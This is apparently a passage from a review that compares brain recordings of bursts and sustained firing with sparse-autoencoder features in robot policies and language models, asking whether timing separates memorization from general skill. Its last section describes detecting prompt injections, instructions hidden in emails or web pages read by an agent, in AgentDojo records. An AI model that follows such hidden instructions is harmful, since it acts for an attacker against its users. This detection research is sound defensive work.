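Brief activity in the lateral entorhinal cortex, which sends information to the hippocampus, can be specific to one occasion. In *Event structure sculpts neural population dynamics in the lateral entorhinal cortex* (2025), Ben Kanter and colleagues recorded hundreds to thousands of cells at once in freely moving rats. The cells' combined activity drifted slowly without repeating, even during sleep, and shifted abruptly at the boundaries between events. According to Neuroscience News' *The Brain Weaves Time Into Memories With Unique Neural Bookmarks*, groups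 of cells firing together caused these shifts, and different groups responded at different boundaries. This could give each event its own time stamp in memory.

Such a burst would suggest a reusable unit if judged by timing alone, but its purpose may be to identify a single event. It belongs with the memorized bursts in the earlier two-by-two table. The slow drift fits the heuristic better because a signal that never repeats can identify a particular period. But the drift continues while the animal sleeps, so unlike a kitchen feature, it doesn't come from an unchanging scene.

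Other cells in the same region respond to kinds of events. Issa, Radvansky and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral entorhinal cortex subpopulations represent experiential epochs surrounding reward*, found separate groups of cells in mice that were active when the animals approached a reward, consumed it and left it. When they moved the reward, the activity of all three groups immediately shifted with it. Suppressing the region impaired the animals' ability to learn the new location. *The Primate Hippocampus Constructs a Temporal Scaffold Anchored to Behavioral Events* (2025) reports that hippocampal activity in monkeys navigating a virtual environment changed abruptly at each relevant event. Many cells responded the same way in environments that looked different.

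*Phasic and tonic neuron ensemble codes for stimulus-environment conjunctions* is the closest match to the contrast between a grasp and a kitchen. Pilkiw, Insel and colleagues (2017) trained rats in two rooms, using signals that predicted a stimulus near the eye, and recorded cells in the lateral entorhinal cortex. Some cells fired briefly in response to particular signals. Nearly all the cells had a sustained firing rate that differed between the rooms, much as the heuristic would predict for a scene.

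But the brief responses depended on which room the rat was in, and the sustained firing rates depended on which signals the rat had encountered there. Sorting the cells by timing would therefore separate two patterns of firing, but it would not separate general information from specific information.

### Steady firing and brief bursts in working memory

Working memory is the ability to keep information in mind for a short time. MIT's *Debate over how working memory works* gives the example of remembering the directions to a new restaurant. In 2018, the *Journal of Neuroscience* published two opposing articles about how brain cells hold information in working memory.

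Constantinidis, Funahashi and colleagues, in *Persistent Spiking Activity Underlies Working Memory*, argue that the brain holds information in working memory through steady firing. Much of their evidence comes from a task in which a monkey briefly sees a spot, waits a few seconds, and then looks towards where it was. In one part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, about 30 percent of the cells stayed active during the wait. Most of these responded more strongly to some locations than to others.

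The firing could have reflected preparation for the eye movement instead of a memory of the spot, so some experiments required the monkeys to look somewhere other than where the spot had appeared. Most prefrontal cells still represented the spot's location. Activity during the wait was also weaker in trials where the monkey made a mistake, and some errors in aged monkeys occurred when the firing stopped before the wait ended.

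In tasks that require holding information in memory, longer-lasting activity goes with better performance. This activity can also represent quite general information. Constantinidis and colleagues list abstract rules, categories and numbers among the things that prefrontal cells maintain through steady firing. A remembered location is specific to the current trial, but a monkey that remembers any of eight possible locations is using a general ability.

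Lundqvist, Herman and Miller (2018), in *Working Memory*, respond that nearly all the evidence for steady firing comes from averages over time and many trials. They argue that activity in single trials often comes in sparse, brief bursts. *A Spiking Working Memory Model Based on Hebbian Short-Term Potentiation* (2017) shows how a network could work this way. In the model, temporary changes in the connections between cells hold the memory, and the cells can be silent for seconds between bursts.

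Averaging activity across trials before measuring its timing could mislead researchers. Suppose a cell fires for 0.3 seconds at a random moment in each three-second delay. In every trial it has one onset and a relative run length of 0.1. Averaged over hundreds of trials, however, its activity would appear weak but continuous throughout the delay, with a relative run length close to 1. Swann and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating onset counts and run lengths within each episode before averaging them.

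Constantinidis and colleagues reply that steady firing need not be perfectly constant. A cell's rate can rise, fall or vary from trial to trial while the group continues to hold the information. They also argue that if cells fired only in occasional strong bursts, spike counts should vary much more between trials during the delay than before it. The measurements they cite show no such increase.

More recent experiments have recorded many cells at once, which lets researchers examine single trials. Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, found that groups of prefrontal cells in monkeys alternated between "On" and "Off" states. During Off states, the cells' firing returned to its spontaneous level and no longer depended on which item the monkey was remembering. The monkeys could evidently keep an item in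 memory through gaps in the activity that represented it.

These gaps have not settled the dispute. In *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* (2025), Mozumder, Wang and colleagues, including Constantinidis, also observed Off states in monkeys, at least partly synchronized between distant cells. They interpret the gaps as widespread fluctuations in how well the cells represent the memory, and conclude that distributed, unsynchronized firing still maintains the memory.

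Recordings from people raise the same problem. Kussovska, Kim and Rungratsameetaweemana (2025), in *Neural heterogeneity shapes the temporal structure of human working memory*, analysed 902 cells from 21 patients who had to remember one to three images over a delay. Of these, 58 were "concept cells", which responded more strongly to one image than to the others. Most concept cells did not stay active throughout the delay, but their average activity persisted. A group's average can look steady when its cells are active at different times, even if no single cell is steady.

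Kussovska and colleagues also tried to identify the remembered image from the concept cells' activity. With one image to remember, accuracy rose from 40 percent using 250-millisecond windows of activity to 80 percent using one-second windows. They take this as evidence against steady firing, which they expect to give similar accuracy at any window length.

That inference is weaker than the single-cell observations, because a longer window also contains more spikes. Suppose a cell fires steadily at four spikes a second for its preferred image and two for the others. The spike counts then differ by an average of half a spike in 250 milliseconds and two spikes in a second. Because the counts vary at random, the larger difference in the longer window makes the images easier to tell apart, even if the firing never pauses.

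Both sides are explaining how the brain performs the same function, working memory. A researcher who knew only that a cell fired in bursts or steadily could not infer that it served working memory, let alone whether the animal could use the same ability in a new task. The pattern also differs between species. Constantinidis and colleagues note that in rodents, individual cells tend to fire for short parts of a delay and together cover all of it, much as units do in some trained recurrent networks.

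The word "burst" can also refer to very different timescales. In *Distinct neural codes in primate hippocampus and lateral prefrontal cortex*, Corrigan, Gulli and colleagues (2022) count spikes as part of a burst if they are no more than 7 milliseconds apart. They recorded 205 hippocampal cells in two monkeys and 333 prefrontal cells in two others while the animals learned which coloured object to choose in a virtual maze. The right colour depended on the wall texture, and the monkeys learned new colours each day.

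In the typical hippocampal cell, 9.2 percent of the gaps between spikes were short enough to count as part of a burst, compared with 2.7 percent in the typical prefrontal cell. Hippocampal bursts also became more frequent as the monkeys learned, while prefrontal bursts did not. Corrigan and colleagues suggest that bursts help the hippocampus store long-term memories by strengthening the connections between cells. This would link brief activity with storing a specific association, which is the reverse of what the heuristic assumes. The evidence is modest, since the correlation between bursting and success was 0.13.

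### One burst per song in zebra finches

Birdsong is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a memorized movement produces sustained activity. A male zebra finch learns a phrase about a second long, called a motif, and sings it nearly the same way each time. The brain area HVC sends signals to another area, RA, which controls the cells that operate the vocal organ.

Hahnloser, Kozhevnikov and Fee, in *An ultra-sparse code underlies the generation of neural sequences in a songbird* (2002), recorded individual cells in singing birds. They identified the HVC cells that connect to RA by stimulating RA and detecting the signals that travelled back. Of the 16 such cells, from three birds, 13 fired a single burst at the same point in every motif, and the other three fired only during calls. The bursts lasted about 6 milliseconds, and their timing varied by less than a millisecond.

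Other cells had very different patterns during the same song:

| Cells | Number recorded in singing birds | Activity during each motif |
|---|---|---|
| HVC cells that connect to RA | 16 | At most one burst |
| HVC cells that connect to another area, called X | 30 | Up to five bursts |
| Probable HVC interneurons, which connect to cells within HVC | 31 | Frequent spikes or bursts throughout |

Cells in RA produce about ten bursts per motif. One memorized song involves single bursts, repeated bursts and activity that lasts throughout, so none of these patterns alone distinguishes memorized behaviour.

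Experiments on sleeping birds suggest that HVC drives the activity in RA. During sleep, RA cells fire in bursts, in patterns like those seen during singing. When Hahnloser and colleagues injected HVC with lidocaine, a drug that blocks spikes, the bursts in RA stopped completely and returned within minutes. They did not run this test on singing birds.

They propose that each HVC cell represents a moment in the song, and that its connections to RA determine which sound the bird makes at that moment. Storing a memorized sequence as brief bursts would help with learning, because the bird could correct a wrong note by changing only the connections of the cells active at that point. If each cell fired many times during the song, correcting one note could spoil others.

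If these cells were treated as features, the robot classifier could change a cell's label from memorized to general just because the same memorized song was recorded for longer. Suppose an HVC cell fires once per motif, with a peak just above the onset threshold. If each recorded episode contains one motif, the LIBERO formula of Swann and colleagues gives the cell a score of 0.39, which counts as memorized. If each episode contains three motifs, the score is 0.97, which counts as general. An interneuron that is continuously active would score 0.31 in both cases.

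The songbird example doesn't refute every version of the heuristic. The HVC bursts had no obvious relation to the start or end of a syllable, so a labeller who required each burst to match a recognizable event might exclude them. But a feature for one moment of a memorized robot movement could easily coincide with a recognizable event, as in the soup can example.

Birdsong also shows that a memorized movement can be reusable in the sense that it works unchanged in new places. A finch can sing the same motif on a new perch. A robot repeating a fixed grasp could succeed in many kitchens, as long as the object was always in the same place relative to the arm.

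### Starting, stopping and continuing a practised sequence

Studies of rats and mice compare performing a sequence from memory with performing it by following cues, which birdsong studies do not. They focus on the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps animals learn and carry out movements.

Xin Jin and Rui Costa (2010) trained mice to press a lever eight times in a row for a reward. As the mice learned, cells in the striatum and a connected region, the substantia nigra, became active specifically at the start or end of the whole sequence. Genetic changes that disrupted the development of this activity also impaired sequence learning. A cell that fired at both ends would have two onsets per sequence, just as F1129 has two for each object the robot moves. The mice developed this start and end activity by practising one sequence, so the activity alone does not show that an animal can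 use the movement flexibly.

The timing of a burst also does not show what information it contains. Cunningham, Regier and Redish (2021) recorded rats that had learned to run laps for food, and found that groups of cells in the dorsolateral striatum fired in a burst as the rats set off. The burst contained more information about where the rat had recently received food than about its next actions, which a plan for the lap should predict. An observer who only matched the burst to a video would probably have called it a signal for starting a run.

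Other cells are active for longer. Xin Jin, Tecuapetla and Costa (2014) trained mice to perform rapid sequences of lever presses. Some cells signalled the start or end of the sequence, but others stayed active, or stayed suppressed, throughout it. The sustained activity varied with how quickly the mice pressed the lever. This activity may therefore help produce the movement by joining the presses into one action, rather than only recording where the animal is.

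As with the option for opening a door, the relative run length of such a cell would depend on how much else the recording included. A start cell and a sustained cell can both contribute to the same practised sequence, but a classifier based on timing might put them in opposite categories.

Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing the question directly. They trained rats to press levers in a certain order. In one condition, visual cues showed the rat which lever to press next. In the other, the rat performed a single sequence without cues, having practised it until it was automatic. They could therefore compare the same sequence of movements with and without cues.

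Cells in the part of the striatum that controls movement followed the details of the movement, such as its speed, in much the same way whether the rat was working from memory or following cues. Their activity therefore did not show which the rat was doing. Destroying this part of the striatum slowed the rats' movements in both conditions, but it disrupted the order of the presses only when the rats had to produce it from memory.

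The same activity can therefore play a different role depending on what else guides the animal. Other parts of the brain could direct the movements without the striatum only when cues supplied the order. Recordings from other brain areas might have distinguished the two conditions, but in the striatum the researchers had to remove tissue to see the difference. The equivalent test for a robot policy would be to silence a group of features both when the policy can locate an object by sight and when it can only follow a familiar path.

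### Differences between neurons and autoencoder features

A neuron is more like a single unit in a robot policy than like a feature, which combines many units. Each lap cell in mice, for example, responds to a combination of place and lap number. An autoencoder trained on recordings of many lap cells might separate the two, producing one feature that stays on for a whole lap and another that comes on briefly at the same place on every lap. These features would differ in timing from the cells, although the mouse's brain had not changed.

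The two kinds of recording also differ in timescale, and calling the activity in both a "burst" hides this. A robot feature that is active for a single DROID timestep, about 67 milliseconds, lasts as long as about eleven successive HVC bursts in a finch. A feature that is active for two seconds during a grasp lasts about as long as two whole motifs, which is more than a hundred times as long as one HVC burst.

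Features and neurons also become inactive for different reasons. Under the TopK rule, a feature can turn off just because others became stronger. Neurons compete too, by inhibiting one another, but no rule fixes how many can be active at once. The finch's interneurons fire throughout the song while neighbouring cells produce one burst each, and both patterns are part of how the circuit works.

The most important difference between the finch and a robot policy without memory is that the finch's brain has its own ongoing activity. Its song circuit can produce sequences of bursts during sleep, when the bird is not singing. A policy without memory could run through a chain of brief features only if each movement changed the camera images or the arm's position enough to trigger the next feature. That is possible, since a robot's movements constantly change its input. The finch recordings show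 that a learned system can store a fixed sequence as a series of bursts, which refutes the claim that memorized movements always produce sustained activity, but they don't show that π0.5 runs through such a chain.

A rat's brain can store an event during the recording, and different groups of entorhinal cells may time-stamp it as it happens, whereas anything a robot policy has memorized comes from earlier training. An entorhinal burst unique to one event is therefore evidence that brief activity can identify an episode, but not that a robot policy stores its training episodes the same way.

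Finally, the numbers of cells and features are not comparable. Hahnloser and colleagues studied 16 HVC cells of one type in singing birds, chosen by where the cells sent their signals. Swann and colleagues classified nearly every feature in a layer. The 30 percent of hippocampal cells with a preferred lap and the 1.6 percent of LIBERO features with a "general" label come from different kinds of samples and tests, so comparing them cannot show whether mice generalize better than robots. Researchers can, however, record every unit in a robot policy and rerun the same input as often as they like, which they cannot do with a mouse.

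## Recall of memorized text and long-lasting features in language models

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers can test it for memorization more directly than they can test a robot, by giving it the beginning of a passage from its training data and checking whether it reproduces the rest word for word.

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) uses a common version of the memorization test on Pythia and GPT-2 models. A sequence counts as memorized if the model, given its first k tokens, reproduces the next k exactly, with k set to 16, 32 or 50. The model uses greedy decoding, always picking the most probable next token.

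A capable model can also correctly predict a short continuation that was not in its training data. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 similar passages from entries that appeared after its training cutoff.

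| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate, from new passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent recall at 10 tokens may therefore be ordinary prediction. This problem nearly disappears at 50 tokens, where the only supposedly new passage that the model reproduced contained text from its training data.

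A failed test is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Cooper and colleagues also compared the probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to each 50-token stretch of *The Da Vinci Code* with the highest probability it gave to any stretch of a newer book by the same author. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of the novel, but it would be likely to reproduce only 12.3 percent word for word within 100,000 attempts.

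In an artificial language, the line between prediction and memorization can be exact. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) built a grammar that allows two million six-token sentences. A model that had learned only the grammar would give every sentence the same probability, or log₂(2,000,000) = 20.93 bits of surprise. Any lower figure must come from information about particular sentences. Their largest model first approached this level on both training and new sentences. Later, its surprise fell below this level on the training sentences and rose on the new ones.

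### Token positions and timesteps

Position in a text corresponds to time in an episode. A sparse autoencoder gives each feature a strength at every token, so onset counts and relative run lengths can be calculated the same way as for robots, though they can mean something quite different.

A language model feature that stays active for 50 tokens has to respond to something other than the current word, because neighbouring tokens can be as different as "the" and "photosynthesis". In a robot policy, neighbouring camera frames are almost identical, so a feature can stay active just by responding to an unchanging background.

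Attention also lets a language model use, at each position in the text, what it computed at all previous positions. A feature could activate once, at a rare name, and still affect the output 50 tokens later without any feature staying active in between. A robot policy whose only input is the current frame has no such access to its earlier computations.

Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so when it recites a memorized text, the tokens it has already written help prompt the next one. Text has no natural equivalent to the end of an episode, so a feature's relative run length depends on the length of the extract the researcher chooses.

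### A few words can start or divert a recitation

*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small model trained on the Pile, a public collection of text and code. Given a 50-token prompt from each of 13,450 paragraphs, the model recited the next 50 tokens perfectly for 442 of them. The researchers then replaced one prompt token at a time with a random one and counted how many tokens the model got right before its first mistake.

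Replacing a single word sometimes had a large effect. In one prompt, replacing "email" shortened the match by 45 tokens, even though the word came about 20 tokens before the recitation began. On average, tokens near the end of the prompt had a larger effect. Memorized continuations were also harder to change than the model's ordinary continuations of other paragraphs.

The score makes recall seem easier to stop than it is, because it doesn't count any text after the first mismatch. In one example, the model would score zero for writing "03" where a newsletter notice had "three actions", even though it then continued reproducing the notice.

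Stoehr and colleagues also found an attention head, a component that selects which earlier tokens to read, that concentrated on rare words. Its attention to a token had a correlation of −0.97 with how common the token was. They suggest that the model may identify a paragraph by its rare words and use them to recall the rest.

Recall of memorized text usually depends on the words before it, even in models that learned to use text on both sides. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained Llama 3.2 models to fill gaps in passages and found that recall still depended strongly on the text before the gap.

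These results fit a brief trigger better than a constant signal, but they concern the prompt rather than the features. A rare word could switch on a feature that stays on for the whole recitation, or it could cause a short burst of activity that later positions access through attention. Replacing the word would disrupt recall in both cases.

### Recited words that the model did not have to memorize

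In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) made two versions of the same Pythia model. They continued training both on the original data, but also repeatedly trained one on 256-token passages published after that data was collected. The other was a control, showing what the model would have predicted without training on those passages.

Huang and colleagues examined 2,000 tokens from passages that a 160-million-parameter model recited. The control predicted about 25 percent of them correctly. A recitation can therefore alternate between memory and ordinary prediction from token to token.

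They also tested whether the prompt contains a signal for the whole passage. While the model was reciting, they replaced its activations at one prompt token and layer with activations from unrelated text. This changed only some of the recited tokens, and later tokens depended on the prompt less often. Many tokens followed from the structure of the sentence instead, as a closing bracket follows from an opening one.

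In another experiment, Huang and colleagues copied activations from the model that had memorized the passages into the control model. The control model could then produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but almost never the next four. They conclude that no single prompt representation holds the whole passage. This is evidence against a signal that the model computes once from the prompt and then uses until the end of the passage. The model could still recompute a steady signal from the words it has already recited, since the first experiment changed only prompt positions.

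Different prompts can also trigger the same memorized text. Huang and colleagues applied methods meant to make GPT-Neo 125M forget particular passages. With two of these methods, the model still reproduced 22 percent of the passages in full when given the original prompts. When they tried about a thousand variations of each prompt, using similar words or a different starting point, at least one variation produced the full text for 56 percent of the passages.

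### Starting and continuing

Recall might need one mechanism to start and another to continue, much as some cells in a mouse's striatum are active at the start of a practised sequence and others throughout it. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for such a division in GPT-Neo 125M. They took 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model recited perfectly and shortened each prompt until the recitation failed. They could then identify the point at which adding one more word of the original could make the model recite the passage again.

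They then searched for circuits, small sets of connections that reproduce most of the model's behaviour on a task. The circuit for starting a recitation had 141 connections (0.43 percent of the total), and the smallest circuit for continuing one had 14.

Disrupting the starting circuit while the model was already reciting lowered its accuracy on the next memorized word from 97 percent to about 13 percent, so this circuit also matters for continuing the recitation. The 14-connection circuit had much less effect on whether a recitation began. Both circuits could also be used to stop recall in other kinds of text, but they were much worse at causing it there.

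The circuits may be incomplete. They worked when Lasy and colleagues swapped in activations from carefully matched texts, but performed badly when the replacements were zeros or averages. The experiment also doesn't measure how long the connections it identifies stay active. A circuit that continues a recitation has to contribute at many tokens, but the features it uses could change with every token.

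### Recall one token at a time

Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, measured where in a passage a model benefits from having seen it before. They compared the model with a reference model that knew the same kind of text but had less exposure to the passage:

ωₜ = log p(xₜ) − log p_ref(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the actual token at position t, and each model predicts it from the tokens before it. In the sentence "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models would give "is" a high probability, so ω would be near zero there. If the first model gave a digit a probability of 0.9 and the reference gave it 0.1, ω would be 2.2.

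Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the highest-scoring tenth of positions accounted for between 30 and 89 percent of the total positive score. For a Qwen3 model trained on school maths problems, runs of positive scores averaged only 1.64 tokens.

Chance could produce runs this short, so they don't establish that recall happens in short bursts. Across the 12 combinations, between 47 and 94 percent of positions had positive scores. If a share p of positions were positive and scattered at random, the average run would be 1 / (1 − p) tokens, which is 1.89 at 47 percent and longer at higher shares. The score also measures how predictable the words are, not how long anything inside the model stays active.

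A second experiment is more relevant to activation timing. Zhang and colleagues built a detector that reads the model's activations at each token and flags the token when the detector's response is strong enough. One version corrected the activations at every flagged token, while the other started only at the second flagged token in a row and so left isolated ones unchanged. The table shows how often the models still reproduced the training text.

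| Model and text | No correction | Every flagged token | From the second in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, the Pile | 66.5% | 14.2% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths problems | 99.7% | 53.8% | 84.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, health texts | 91.3% | 2.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, personal records seen 8 times | 100% | 84% | 100% |

In Pythia, ignoring isolated responses made little difference. When Zhang and colleagues set both versions to act equally often, requiring two flagged tokens in a row lowered recall by 49.0 points, compared with 45.4 for a stricter threshold on single tokens. Activity lasting at least two tokens was therefore a slightly better target than activity that was merely strong. In the Qwen models, ignoring isolated and first responses removed most or all of the effect. But part of that effect was general damage, and on the health texts, correcting every flagged token badly impaired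 the model's other predictions.

A single wrong word also makes an exact-match test fail, so correcting a few tokens can change the test's result even if the recall lasts for the whole passage.

Together, the experiments suggest that a few distinctive words often trigger recall, and that the model then continues with help from the text it has just written and its general knowledge of language. They do not show a single steady signal that sustains recall from the beginning of a passage to the end, but they don't rule one out, because none of them tracked individual sparse-autoencoder features through a recitation to see how long each stayed active.

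### Sorting by how widely the model uses its weights

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses loss curvature, not timing, to separate recall from other abilities. Loss curvature describes how sharply a model's prediction error rises as its weights change in a particular direction. Averaged over many texts, curvature is high in directions that many of the texts rely on. It is close to zero in a direction that matters for only one passage, even though changing the weights in that direction may sharply raise the error on that passage.

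At one layer of OLMo-2 7B, the half of the directions with the lowest average curvature responded 23.1 percent more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26 percent more strongly to the other text. When Merullo and colleagues removed low-curvature directions from three layers, exact recitation of training passages fell from 99.9 to 3.4 percent. Recitation of famous historical quotations, which they had not used to design the edit, fell to 16.1 percent.

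| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Average curvature is closer to episode coverage than to run length, since it depends on how many different texts use a direction. It also has the same weakness as coverage. In one maths problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Adding numbers is a reusable skill, but the model may do it with weights that few other texts need. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorized such sums or calculates them with specialized machinery.

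### Features that learn how long to last

An ordinary sparse autoencoder treats every token separately. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether its features remain detectable in the model's activations at later tokens. After a feature fired, the activations continued to point partly in that feature's direction. This alignment faded more slowly in real documents than in a mixture of sentences from different documents, and the rate of fading varied widely between features.

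Their Persistent SAE therefore learns a persistence coefficient λ for each feature, and uses it to update a running state h from the feature's activation a at the current token:

hₜ = λ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) aₜ

Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 at the first token and 0 at the next two, and its state starts at zero:

| Token | Activation | State with λ = 0.1 | State with λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
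| 1 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.081 |

The fast feature responds strongly and is almost gone two tokens later. The slow one barely responds to a single token but keeps most of its value, so it becomes strong only if activations continue. The design allows λ up to 0.999, at which a state takes about 693 tokens to fall by half.

The rule resembles the one that let Kobayashi and colleagues' agents retain a target, except that λ is fixed after training. No one specifies which features should be slow, and a high λ is useful only if carrying a feature forward helps to reconstruct later activations.

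Luo and colleagues trained these autoencoders on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 features each. Most features were fast. For comparison, they defined the slowest 1 percent, about 164 features, as "slow" and the fastest half as "fast". The fast features often responded to particular letters, parts of words or grammatical patterns, and were easier to explain than the slow ones in an automated test.

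The slow features tracked the subject of the text. Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different fields, such as astronomy and European history, into continuous texts and trained a simple classifier to identify the current field at each token. The classifier did nearly as well with the slowest features as with features chosen using the correct field labels. It did much worse with the fastest features.

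This is the opposite of what the robot heuristic would predict. A feature for European history would stay on throughout a history question and off during questions about other fields. In a collection of texts covering many fields, the robot classifier would probably label the feature memorized, because it is active in one long run and appears in few of them. But many texts share the same subject, including texts the model has never seen.

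The same slow feature can also look bursty or sustained, depending on whether someone plots its activations or its state. Activations of slower features were relatively common at punctuation marks and conjunctions, while those of faster features were relatively common at nouns. A slow feature might therefore activate briefly at every comma while its state lasts for the whole paragraph, so its onset count would be high for activations and low for the state.

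### Temporal SAEs

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same two language models but decided in advance which features should be steady. They reserved 20 percent of features for high-level information and the other 80 percent for details. During training, an extra objective rewards the high-level features for being similar at neighbouring tokens of one text and different between texts. Rewarding differences between texts keeps these features from becoming constant.

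The high-level features grouped exam questions by subject, while the others grouped words by part of speech. When Bhalla and colleagues joined a Latin passage by Newton, a genetics question and an English translation of the *Bhagavad Gita*, the strongest features changed at the boundaries and stayed fairly steady in between. An ordinary autoencoder's strongest features changed almost from word to word. The steady features also matched the subject, which is more informative than their steadiness because training rewarded steadiness but provided no subject labels.

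The long-lasting features also grouped tokens by the individual question they came from, so such features can represent specific things as well as general ones. A feature that identifies the current question is not necessarily a memory of that question, because the model can identify the question from the text in its context.

Choosing in advance which features should be steady may not work as well as learning their timescales. Luo and colleagues tested Temporal SAEs and found no clear difference in how long signals lasted between the high-level features and the rest. In Pythia, the high-level features even changed more from token to token.

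The subject experiments show that lasting features can be general, but they do not compare memorized passages with new ones. A direct test would run a Persistent SAE on paragraphs the model recites and on similar paragraphs it doesn't, then compare the λ values of the features active in each. If the heuristic applies to language models, features active only during recitation should be unusually slow.

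### Following features through an agent's task

Luo and colleagues also applied their method to records of a language-model agent, Llama-3.3-70B, doing banking, travel and office tasks from AgentDojo. AgentDojo is a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or web page. The researchers compared records that contained no attack with records of failed attacks only, so that no harmful action would reveal the attack.

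A second model, Gemma-2-2B, processed each record. Luo and colleagues trained a linear classifier at the last token of the suspicious material to detect an injection, then applied it without retraining to positions up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and ordinary autoencoders were best at detecting the attack at first, but their accuracy fell towards chance at later positions. The slow features gave a clearer signal at longer distances.

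The slow features also influenced the reading model's answer when it was asked whether an injection had occurred. Shifting the model's activations along directions built from these features moved its answer towards "yes" or "no", depending on the direction of the shift. The effect was larger and more consistent than with features from the other autoencoders.

In this experiment, a lasting signal carries a fact about the current task, and the classifier can recognize that signal in different tasks. The experiment measures how long evidence of an attack stays readable. It does not test whether timing distinguishes memorized behaviour from skill.

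The features also belong to the model that read the records, not to the agent that acted. Luo and colleagues point out that they have not shown any effect on the agent's decisions. The 350 tokens are a distance in text, which may cover several short tool calls or only part of one long step.
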